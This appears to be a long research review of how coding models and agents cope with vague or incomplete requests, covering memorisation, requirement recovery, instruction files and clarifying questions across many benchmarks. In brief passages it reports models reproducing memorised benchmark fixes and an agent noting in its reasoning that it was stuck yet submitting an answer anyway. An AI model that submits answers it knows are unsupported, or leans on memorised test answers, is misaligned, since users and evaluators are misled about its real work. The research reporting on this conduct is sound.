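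Richter and Papadakis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B problems from MBPP, HumanEval (another set of short Python problems) and LiveCodeBench (a set of programming competition problems). By default, each model wrote ten programs per problem. The researchers ran the programs on the same inputs and treated those with identical outputs as one reading of the problem. They recorded a harmful collapse when all ten programs behaved identically and were wrong.

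With the original descriptions, this happened on over 10% of problems in MBPP and 3% in HumanEval. On LiveCodeBench the rate ranged from 18% to 32%, depending on the model. The LiveCodeBench rate is weak evidence of misreading, because competition problems are hard and a model can understand one but choose the wrong algorithm. When the researchers used deliberately underspecified descriptions, the rate on LiveCodeBench hardly changed. On MBPP it rose to between 23% and 55%, which is much better evidence that missing or unclear information was causing the errors.

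The programs disagreed more on average when descriptions were underspecified, so disagreement is a useful warning that details are missing. Agreement is much weaker evidence that a description is complete, as GPT-4.1-mini's results on underspecified descriptions show. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Underspecified descriptions | All ten programs agree | All ten agree and are wrong | Share of unanimous answers that are wrong |
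|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% | 46% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% | 58% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% | 87% |
| HumanEval | 76.2% | 11.0% | 14% |
| LiveCodeBench | 53.3% | 31.9% | 60% |

Ten answers from one model all come from the same learned probabilities, so they don't amount to ten independent opinions. If a model has a 97% chance of choosing the same wrong reading each time, all ten answers will share it about 74% of the time. More samples would reveal rarer readings, but Richter and Papadakis calculate that reducing the chance of an unseen reading to below 1%, with 95% confidence, takes about 300 samples per problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MBPP, that would cost over $391. Even then, the user would learn only how consistently the model chooses a reading, and a tool that asks a question only when answers differ would miss a wrong reading they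 all share.

A collapse isn't necessarily bad inference, either. The expected-value rule would also pick the same response every time, even for the occasional user who wanted something unusual. "The largest number" is arguably the more natural reading of "maximum value", and the models had no information showing that the test's author meant integers. The contradictory descriptions are an extreme case, since the model has to choose between conflicting instructions and the tests accept only the original meaning.

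### Inference or memory

A model that passes a public benchmark's tests despite a vague description may be relying on memory, as GPT-5.2 did with the Django setting. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's original fixes from memory.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested systematically for this kind of memory in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They split each SWE-bench Verified description into pieces and showed them to a model one at a time, from broad to specific, without access to the project's files. Human experts then judged whether the model's output contained details of the task that it had not yet been shown. Every model showed signs of this on more than 65% of tasks, and could recall parts of the actual fix or the tests on more than 18%. The second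 figure is more worrying because the first also counts correctly naming the affected file, which a model might do from general knowledge of a popular project.

Memory could distort comparisons between full and vague prompts. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks with full prompts and loses a third of those successes when the prompts become vague, for a retention rate of 67%. But if 18 of the 60 points come from remembered fixes that the model can still recall with vague prompts, only the other 42 points fall by a third, to 28. The model then solves 46% of tasks with vague prompts, and its retention rises to 77% without any better understanding of users. Memory could also lower retention, if the model needs the missing details to recall a fix.

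To see how much familiarity helps, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects by rewording the descriptions, renaming files and functions, and rearranging and rewriting code without changing what it did. Success rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. On tasks created after the models' release, the same changes made the agents work longer but didn't lower their success rates. The disguise doesn't seem to make tasks much harder in themselves, so at least part of the fall probably reflects lost familiarity with the benchmark.

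Memory can also mislead a model. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) found that removing a single requirement from a programming problem sometimes improved the model's answer. In one LiveCodeBench problem about visiting every city by road, a model used the length of the longest single road when it needed the length of the longest route between two cities. It solved the problem after the researchers deleted a limit on road lengths. They think the limit had led the model to a familiar but wrong solution.

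Across LiveCodeBench, changes to the wording fixed about as many answers as they broke. Random variation between runs could explain much of this pattern, although 69 problems improved consistently across several models. On HumanEval, where the descriptions are short and rarely repeat information, the changes broke far more answers than they fixed. How much a missing detail hurts a model's performance depends partly on whether the rest of the prompt still implies it.

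Tasks that a model can't have memorised test inference more cleanly. *BenchChecker* (2026) looked at 25 bugs that models had failed to repair and whose fixes they had not seen. None of the descriptions hinted at the solution. Models may struggle to fill that gap without memory to help, but many of the failures may instead be due to the difficulty of the bugs, since 15 of them also needed changes in several files.

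Researchers can also rule out memory by making the right answer depend on context. AmbiBench does this by giving the same sentence different labels in different exercises. A similar test for coding agents could make the same request, to fix the empty-input crash, in two projects. In one, the other loading functions return empty tables, and in the other they raise errors, so no single remembered fix would be right in both.

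## How agents recover missing requirements from files and tools

An agent could pass a test like that only by looking at the other loading functions. Agents can find much of what a short request leaves out by reading the project's files or running the code.

### From a one-line report to a requirement

To fix the crash on empty input, a careful agent searches for the loading code and runs it on an empty file. The error message shows which line fails. The agent then reads the neighbouring functions, the code that calls them and the existing tests. If three similar functions return an empty table, it can infer the requirement that an empty file should produce an empty table and files with data should load as before. After editing the function, it repeats the crashing case and runs the project's tests.

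*ContextBench* (2026) reports that repeated searching with basic shell commands recovers a substantial part of the code an agent needs, and that more complex methods sometimes do worse. Some research systems infer missing requirements in a separate step. In *REAgent* (2026), an agent follows links between parts of the code and writes structured requirements before anyone attempts a fix. The system in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) records each project convention as a behaviour, along with the files it governs, when it applies and any exceptions. Exceptions matter here because a fourth loading function might raise an error for a good reason.

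*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares two models on a Django bug that made a number-formatting function lose precision. Both used the same framework, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, made 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. The runs took 37 and 36 actions, but only Claude's fix worked.

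Across 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, agents that waited longer before their first edit also solved more tasks (rank correlation 0.68), as did agents that spent more of their steps on checking (0.50). But each agent waited about equally long on simple and complex tasks, so early reading may be a habit of stronger models rather than the cause of their success. One agent solved 78% of tasks while spending almost no steps on checking.

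An agent can also find the right file and still miss the requirement. Among the tasks that needed only a small change to one file, there were 12 that no agent solved. The best agents found the right file every time, but in ten cases they misjudged where to make the change or how much to change. In one, a saved figure's resolution doubled each time it was reopened on a high-resolution Mac screen. The agent tried to stop the doubling in the display code, while the developers' three-line fix corrected the resolution value when the program saved the figure.

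### What the files cannot supply

| Missing from the request | Where an agent can look | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault lies | Error messages, a reproduced crash | Which layer of the code to fix |
| Names and existing behaviour | Code, callers, tests | Whether the user wants the behaviour to change |
| Project conventions | Similar functions, contribution rules | Which example to follow if they differ |
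| The user's own preference | Nowhere, unless someone recorded it | Almost everything |

An agent can discover some requirements only by running something, as in several cases in *RepoMAS* (2026). It cannot find a preference that exists only in the user's head, however long it searches.

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents happen to meet such preferences. They took 19 tasks from one developer's history of correcting coding agents and removed the preferences from the prompts. One preference was for the agent to delete its debugging files before finishing. Six models satisfied an average of 31.6% of the 29 preferences tested, presumably because some matched the models' habits.

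In a larger experiment with simulated users, models with higher task scores did not violate fewer user preferences. On travel-planning tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna 57.5, but without memory of earlier sessions they violated a preference on 56.2% and 56.5% of questions, respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest task score, 53.7, and the fewest violations, 37.8%. Haiku isn't necessarily better at inferring preferences, since a less complete answer may offer fewer chances to violate one. But if frontier models do handle vague requests better, guessing personal preferences of this kind is unlikely to be the reason.

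### How SWE-RPG separates the stages

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) examines where in this process agents go wrong, using 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java repositories. The researchers started with more than 2,000 real issues and the code changes that resolved them, excluded overlaps with existing benchmarks, and kept 113 bug fixes and 50 new features. The agents received the original requests, which averaged 301 words. The study therefore tests how agents handle what ordinary written reports leave implicit, and the results may differ for one-line messages.

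Each task has separate reference answers for three stages:

- **Clarification:** an average of 4.5 questions and answers about requirements the request leaves implicit. Interviews with ten experienced engineers supplied the six categories, such as functional intent, interfaces and naming conventions.
- **Planning:** an average of two steps, with about 12 constraints. The researchers had a coding agent follow each step and checked that the result was equivalent to the developers' code.
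- **Code:** the developers' own change and the tests for it.

In one task, a user of OpenRefine, a data-cleaning tool, reports that importing tab-separated files removes leading and trailing spaces from values even when trimming is off. The reference clarifying question is whether the fix should affect other formats too. It should not, because comma-separated files must behave as before.

GPT-5.4 drafted the clarification and planning references from the request, the repository, the developers' discussion, the final change and the tests. Another agent checked the clarifications for supporting evidence, and two of the researchers reviewed all the references.

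Zhou, Chong and colleagues ran three agent frameworks with six models, twice on every task. GPT-5.6 Sol then read a shortened log of each run and judged whether the agent had covered each point in the references. Its judgements matched people's on 48 of 50 sampled points. It also identified the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong in each failed run, and agreed with people in 46 of 50 cases.

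The average success rate was 31.5%. Among the frameworks, OpenCode averaged 33.0%, Claude Code 32.8% and Codex 28.5%. The models differed much more than the frameworks did. Kimi K3 averaged 46.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 38.7%, while Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 fell between 22.3% and 29.2%. Combinations of model and framework ranged from 17.8% for MiniMax M3 in Codex to 49.7% for Kimi K3 in OpenCode. Mehtiyev and Assunção likewise found that the model mattered more than the framework, and that the gap between frameworks shrank from 19.4 points to 0.9 over three generations of Claude models.

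Missed requirements were the largest group of failures for most combinations, accounting for 24.5% to 46.0% of runs, compared with 7.4% to 37.4% for coding failures and 5.5% to 17.8% for planning failures. Agents were best at recovering the purpose and scope of a change. Codex covered only about 42% of the reference points on code structure and on the details of data structures.

### Whether missed requirements are the main bottleneck

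Zhou, Chong and colleagues conclude that recovering implicit requirements is the main bottleneck. Their labels support a weaker conclusion, because the judge assigned each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. Suppose an agent misses a requirement and so changes how OpenRefine handles comma-separated files, and it also writes faulty code for tab-separated ones. The judge would label this a requirement failure, but the run would still have failed if the agent had known the requirement.

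DeepSeek V4 Pro's results in two frameworks show that the labels can be a poor guide to success. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other three.

| Framework | Solved | Requirement failures | Coding failures | Planning and other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 40.5% | 26.4% | 23.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Code | 39.3% | 40.5% | 7.4% | 12.8% |

With Codex, the same model's rate of requirement failures was 14 points lower, but it solved barely more tasks because coding failures were more common. Perhaps many tasks contain several obstacles, so an agent that gets past one fails at the next. The frameworks might also leave different evidence in their logs. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) found reproducible differences in how agents worked even when their success rates were nearly equal.

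On planning, OpenCode covered only 43.8% of the reference points about where to make a change, compared with 79.7% for Claude Code, yet its success rate was slightly higher. An agent can't fix code without finding it, so the low coverage probably means in part that OpenCode's agents wrote less in their logs about what they were doing. The logs could also omit requirements that the agents understood.

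A missed requirement is also hard to separate from poor engineering. In one task examined in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), the correct solution renewed a login token before it expired, while the agent's code retried after a failure. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice and argues that agents mostly fail through lack of skill. The SWE-RPG judge could reasonably have called the same choice a missed requirement.

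SWE-RPG shows that agents often miss implicit requirements, but it doesn't establish how many of the runs that missed them would otherwise have succeeded. A stronger test would give agents the clarification answers and count how many more tasks they solved. Kim and colleagues found that stating the desired behaviour and motivation improved agents' performance, so missing information causes at least some failures.

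It also doesn't show whether stronger models recover more requirements, because the coverage scores are averages over all six models and a higher success rate could come from better coding. Mehtiyev and Assunção's results give some indirect evidence that stronger models do recover more. The agent with Claude Opus 4.5 typically read for about nine steps before editing, while the one with the much older Claude 3 Opus edited immediately. More reading should uncover more requirements, though neither study measures that by model.

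### How much the description matters

If missing requirements caused most failures, we might expect the wording of a task to predict whether an agent solves it. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, tested this on 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories. One agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands framework, had attempted each task about five times on average. They trained statistical models to predict success from 54 features of the correct code change, the repository and the task description.

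The middle column below gives the chance that the prediction ranks a task the agent solved at least once above one it never solved. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Features used | Ranking score | Variation in success rate explained |
|---|---|---|
| Code change | 0.846 | 37.5% |
| Repository | 0.839 | 35.0% |
| Description | 0.599 | 2.5% |
| Code change and repository | 0.861 | 40.1% |
| All three | 0.863 | 40.6% |

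The description added almost nothing to the prediction once the other features were known. Tasks were harder when the correct change deleted many lines or consisted of scattered edits, and when the repository was large. The description mattered more for moderately difficult tasks. At least one of its features was among the five strongest influences on the prediction for 70.3% of those tasks, compared with 26.8% of the easiest and 6.8% of the hardest. This makes sense if agents fail at very hard changes even when the wording is clear and can make easy ones even when it isn't.

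Al-Haque and Johnson measured sentence structure, such as the number of pronouns and the length of chains joined by "and", but not missing information. "Fix the crash" has simple grammar but could leave the intended result unclear, while a long, awkward bug report might contain everything the agent needs. The repository's score may also be too high, because tasks from the same repository could appear in both the training and test data, so the prediction could partly reflect which projects were hard. The study is good evidence that a model's lead can come from handling large, scattered changes, but weak evidence about whether it comes from handling vague requests.

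Mehtiyev and Assunção's results also suggest that information that helps an agent find a bug may do little to show it the right fix. Two-thirds of the 12 small tasks that no agent solved came with code to reproduce the bug, compared with about a quarter of similarly small tasks that every agent solved.

### Instruction files and memory

Users can also write down requirements in advance instead of repeating them in each request. For example, a project's AGENTS.md file might include a rule that loading functions must return an empty table and log a warning when a file has no rows. An agent that has read the rule can then act on "this crashes on empty input, fix it" without guessing which behavior the user wants.

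Instruction files have had little effect on agents' success rates in experiments so far. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories. Files written by the projects' developers raised success by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance, and files written by a model lowered it by 2%. Model-written files also raised costs by more than 20%, partly because agents read more code and ran more tests. The agents did follow the instructions. For example, they used a Python tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

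However, Gloaguen and colleagues found many of the original descriptions too vague to test, so they had a model rewrite them all with precise specifications. The rewritten descriptions already supplied much of the information that an instruction file could have added. A fairer test of the file's value would pair it with the original, vague descriptions.

Khatri tested Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks, using developers' descriptions of their own code changes as prompts. With the full instruction file, Claude Code's success rate rose from 53.3% to 55.6% and Codex's fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. A study this small would miss even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time. The files seemed to change how Claude worked in one project, where they warned that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude ran the full suite less often and took about a quarter less time.

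Success rates can also miss the benefit entirely, because users care about how an agent does the work. *ANCHOR* (2026) covers 78 types of constraint that developers impose, such as which files an agent may change and how it should report its work. An agent can break these constraints and still pass every test. For much the same reason, *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) proposes a separate check for compliance with a project's written contribution rules.

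Memory can also supply missing requirements, without the user having to write a file. When Zhou, Guo and colleagues gave agents all the developer's recorded rules, the agents met 55.0% of the preferences, up from 31.6%. Agents using Mem0, a general memory tool that retrieved up to five notes on past corrections, met 42.5%. Turning the relevant rules into explicit checks on the agents' work raised the share of preferences met to 70.1%. Without such checks, agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plans and then failed to follow it.

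Better memory may reveal differences between models that don't appear without it. On ClawArena, a set of tasks in which information changes over time, all three models violated a preference in at least 98.8% of rounds when they had no memory. With TellOnce, which learns rules from corrections and checks them, the rate fell to 34.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 39.2% for Sol, but only to 68.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On the travel tasks, though, all three rates ended up between 12.6% and 14.5%.

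*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that popular benchmark frameworks such as SWE-agent and OpenHands don't keep memory between tasks, while Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and several other tools for everyday work do. Someone who sends the same short message through two products may therefore think one model understands them better when its tool has just stored more of their earlier corrections.

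## When models ask for missing information

When only the user knows the missing information, an agent has to guess or ask. Asking a clarifying question before or during the work can prevent a wrong guess, but it also interrupts a user who may have wanted to hand over the job and not think about it again.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose the likeliest reading of a request has probability *p* of being right. A successful result is worth 1 to the user, a wrong result costs *L*, and a question costs *c*. A model that acts on the likeliest reading can expect a value of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks first and the answer settles the matter, the value is 1 − *c*. Subtracting one from the other shows that asking pays when

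(1 − *p*)(1 + *L*) > *c*

A model should ask when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the burden of asking, *c*. The expected loss is the chance of a wrong guess times what the user loses by it, which is the missed success (counted as 1) plus the harm from the mistake, *L*. With *L* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, a model that is 80% sure should ask, because the expected loss is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The break-even point is 95%, so a model that is 97% sure, with an expected loss of 0.06, should go ahead.

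For the program that crashes on empty input, the best response without asking the user was to skip the file and log a warning, a compromise with an expected value of 0.59. Asking a question that reveals what the user wants would have an expected value of 0.9, after a 0.1 penalty for asking.

The rule assumes that the model does the work correctly once it knows what the user wants. If it succeeds only a fraction *s* of the time, the left side becomes *s*(1 − *p*)(1 + *L*). For a model with *s* = 0.2 that is 80% sure of its reading, the left side falls to 0.08, and asking is no longer worthwhile. So models that code better have more reason to ask. The model also needs a good estimate of *p*, which is hard to get if it can settle on the same wrong reading every time, as Richter and Papadakis found.

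Some researchers build a similar rule into the agent's instructions. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents doing simulated household tasks rate from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, and must ask for clarification once the rating reaches a set threshold. A fixed threshold doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, separates uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's uncertainty about its own predictions. That distinction matters because the user can usually resolve only the first.

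### Ambig-SWE

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether coding agents notice missing information, ask for it and make use of the answers. They took the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and had GPT-4o summarise each description so that an agent would understand the general problem but could not solve it from the summary alone. Six models then worked in three settings:

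- **Full:** the agent gets the original description and the developers' discussion of it, and cannot ask questions.
- **Hidden:** the agent gets only the summary, and nothing in the prompt mentions questions.
- **Interaction:** the agent gets the summary and must put questions to a user simulator, a language model that plays the user and holds information the agent lacks. The simulator knows the full description, the discussion and which files need changing.

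All six models solved significantly more tasks in the interaction setting than in the hidden one, up to 74% more, but still fewer than with the full description. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-description success rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Claude 3.5 Haiku reached about the same percentage as Claude 3.5 Sonnet despite being much weaker at coding, so coding ability alone doesn't explain how much a model gains from answers.

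In a second experiment, agents could choose whether to ask questions. Each agent received either a full description or a summary, chosen at random, with one of three instructions. The neutral instruction was to ask if anything was unclear, and the moderate one was to check carefully before starting. With the strong instruction, the agent was told that its success depended on having all the details. An ideal agent would ask about every summary and never about a full description. In the table, "needless questions" is the share of full descriptions that an agent asked about, and "missed gaps" is the share of summaries that it didn't ask about.

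| Model | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, moderate | Accuracy, strong | Needless questions, strong | Missed gaps, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 84% | 76% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 54% | 57% | 63% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

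An agent scores about 50% whether it never asks, like Qwen 3 Coder, or asks almost every time, like Llama under strong encouragement.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder perform about equally well on the ordinary benchmark, so a buyer couldn't tell from their scores that one asks about most vague requests when strongly encouraged and the other asks about none.

Comparing Claude with Qwen doesn't show that Claude is much better at completing vague tasks. For the interaction setting, the researchers had to add a phase in which Qwen could only ask questions. Qwen then asked 6.0 questions per task to Claude's 4.0, obtained slightly more information, and had a similar success rate. The published success rates conflict, however. The discussion gives 46% for Qwen and 41.8% for Claude, while a breakdown by the type of information obtained implies about 55% and 62%. Qwen could ask useful questions and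 use the answers, but it didn't start asking on its own. A company building a product on Qwen could add a compulsory question phase, but this would also interrupt users whose requests were already complete.

Claude placed less of a burden on the user. It explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there, while Qwen asked immediately, sometimes about details it could have found in the code. When the simulator told Qwen which files to change, Qwen tended to search for them anyway.

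The experiment probably made the gaps easier to notice than they are in everyday use. Its summaries left out code and error messages, which real users often include even in vague reports, and most people wouldn't type the strong encouragement it used. With the neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 44% of the gaps.

### Whether good coders ask good questions

*Ambig-SWE* tested models from 2025 and earlier. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested some later models on 419 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Two doctoral students deleted one to three necessary details from each problem and wrote the question that would recover each detail. In one problem, the program must print "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. At each turn, the model either asks one question or writes the program. It has no project files to consult, so the test measures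 the model without an agent's tools.

Fang and colleagues score the questions mainly by the turn-discounted key question rate. A question about a missing detail earns 1 point if it comes first, 0.63 if it comes second and 0.5 if it comes third. The rate is the total divided by the best possible total for that number of relevant questions. If one detail is missing and the model asks something irrelevant before asking about it, the score is 0.63. A model that asks one good question and stops gets full marks even if a second detail is still missing, so they pair the rate with a second measure that falls when a model uses too few or too many rounds.

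| Model | Solved, complete problems | Solved, details missing | Questions per problem | Key question rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 41.1% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 39.1% | 1.54 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% | 38.2% | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 27.7% | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 29.8% | 2.22 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0% | 27.2% | 1.26 | 0.22 |

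The problems needed about 1.6 questions each on average. GPT-4o, the weakest coder, asked about the missing details as effectively as GPT-5, the strongest. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was allowed to reason before answering, its key question rate stayed at 0.12 and its success rate when details were missing fell from 38.2% to 34.3%.

These results also suggest that asking isn't the main reason some models handle vague problems better. Claude and Qwen nearly tied on complete problems and both rarely asked anything, yet Claude scored 10.5 points higher on the vague ones. Claude may have guessed the missing details better, or it may have memorized the original problems, which are public. The near-tie is also uncertain. The scores on complete problems are all multiples of 1/80, and the benchmark comes with 80 complete problems, so each score is probably based on only those 80 and could be off by several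 points.

A few months later, the same team tested newer models in *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), allowing each model up to five questions per problem and setting it to low reasoning effort. GPT-5.5 asked about only 15.1% of the missing details, hardly more than the 14.3% for the weaker GPT-5-mini, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 31.8%. But 59% of GPT-5.5's questions concerned a missing detail, compared with 21% of GPT-5-mini's.

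CONTRA is also the name of the team's method for choosing questions. The model proposes two plausible answers to each possible question, writes three programs for each answer and runs them on the same inputs. If the two groups of programs behave the same way, it drops the question, since the answer wouldn't change the result. With this method, GPT-5.5 found 36.7% of the missing details, and half of its questions were on target. An older method, ClarifyGPT, generates questions when several programs written for the same request behave differently. With GPT-5.5, it found 28.5% of the details, but only a fifth of its questions were on target, partly because programs can differ for reasons unrelated to the request, such as bugs.

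*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measures the quality of an agent's questions over a whole conversation. It uses three vague versions of each of 750 programming problems, made by removing the goal, removing technical conditions or replacing a precise term with a loose one. Key question coverage is the share of the user's essential intentions that the agent's questions address. Missing premises recall is the share of missing technical conditions that the agent has cleared up by the end, and average turns to clarify is the number of turns that took. GPT-5-Coder cleared up 95.1% of the missing conditions in an average of 1.5 turns. Claude Opus 4.1 cleared up 93.0%, while Qwen2.5-Coder was the slowest, at 2.4 turns. The average number of turns excludes conditions that the agent never cleared up, so an agent that resolves one easy point immediately and misses everything else looks very efficient.

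These scores are far higher than those on *ClarifyCodeBench*, where a model can write the program without asking questions. *ClarEval* scores the questions in an agent's replies, so it is a better test of how well agents ask questions than of whether they choose to ask them.

### Gaps that appear during the work

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, from Scale AI (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), is the most demanding test of whether models ask for missing information. It uses 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database questions from the BIRD benchmark. In each task, human experts removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary details. For example, one database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The experts rejected any gap that an agent could fill from the files or by trying a common default, such as three retries.

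Agents could use a tool to put questions to another language model. It gave them the missing detail if the question targeted it, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. The table shows how often agents solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
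| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

On database questions, the two GPT models tied when they had full information but were 12 points apart when they had to ask for it. Claude's lead over GPT-5.3-Codex grew from 4.7 points with full information to 34.0 when the models had to ask. On software tasks, Gemini led Claude by 15.6 points with full information but trailed it by 4.1 points without it. These results are much stronger evidence than the comparison of Qwen and Claude that tests with full information can hide gaps between models, because they are based on finished work.

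The scoring magnifies differences in asking, though, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. With four gaps, an agent that resolves each one 60% of the time would pass about 13% of single attempts, while an agent that resolves each one 90% of the time would pass about 66%. The experts also made sure that guessing would almost never work, so a model that is good at inferring what people want gets little credit for it. These results therefore apply only to asking, which is one way of handling vague requests.

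Most of the gaps become apparent only as the agent works. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions without access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models usually failed to detect that anything was missing and proceeded on wrong assumptions, while Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

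Developers can train models to ask for missing information. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for relevant questions and penalised irrelevant ones. The trained model found more gaps in requests and solved more tasks, and training on database questions also helped with software tasks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) pursues the same aim for software tasks, and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* does so for agents that handle orders and bookings.

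Scores have risen quickly since then. As of December 5, 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 in this ranking but scored 24% across both kinds of task in the paper, so the new scores aren't strictly comparable with the old ones. Developers may also have trained on similar tasks, since 200 of the benchmark's 300 are public.

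In the current ranking, GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32.3, although the two nearly tie on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The result supports OpenAI's statement that Astra asks focused questions when the answer matters. Astra is also a better coder on some tests, but Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that earlier models could mostly solve with full information, so coding ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Testing both models with full information would show how much of the gap it does explain.

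Claude Fable 5.2 also leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 18 points, which suggests an advantage on tasks that hide several details nobody could guess. But the ranking doesn't simply follow general strength. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, at 65.7, is level with GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 47.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 38.5, although Pro was the better coder of the two in Kim and colleagues' experiment. (The margin on each score is about five or six points.)

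### How much depends on the tools around the model

Scale Labs runs nearly all of these models in one framework, SWE-agent. In products, the framework and its instructions can matter as much as the model. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 underspecified versions of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. A single agent that could ask questions solved 61.2% of them. Adding a second agent to look for missing information while the first wrote the code raised the success rate to 69.4%.

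*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article for users of OpenAI's Codex, gives more figures from the study. Claude solved 54.8% of the tasks without asking questions and 70.4% with full descriptions, so the pair of agents made up nearly all of the loss from missing details. It asked questions on 69% of the tasks. On the rest it did about as well as an agent that couldn't ask, which suggests that most of those tasks didn't need a question. Another model, Kimi K2.6, also reached 69.4% with two agents, but it asked an average of 8.7 questions per task, while Claude asked 3.1 on the tasks where it asked any. Many users would probably prefer to work with Claude, a difference that the success rates don't show.

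A second agent helps less on some benchmarks. When *CONTRA* tested the method with GPT-5.5 on *ClarifyCodeBench*, the share of missing details the model asked about rose only from 15.1% to 20.3%, and the share of its questions that were on target fell from 59% to 34%.

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) moved from SWE-agent to commercial coding products. In SWE-agent, GPT-5.5 had scored 29% and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 27%. With default settings, GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 7% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code solved 3%, partly because some products discourage questions once the agent has started to write code. Stronger instructions and an extra tool for asking raised these figures to 53% and 15%. GPT-5.5 responded best when told that it must ask. Claude Code often tried to infer the answer from the code, and it improved by 22% when the researchers told it not to.

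Comparing the two products with the stronger instructions might suggest that GPT-5.5 is far better at handling incomplete requests, but the models show no difference in SWE-agent. Which company's models ask more questions also varies by test. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each ran 100 sessions on simulated office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On HiL-Bench, however, the GPT models of the time asked the least.

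### Asking first or showing a draft

An agent that asks many questions can be worse than no agent. Trinh and colleagues point out that answering fifty questions about one task would take longer than doing the work by hand. The tests above probably understate this problem, because simulated users answer immediately and never lose patience. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may be more cooperative than real people.

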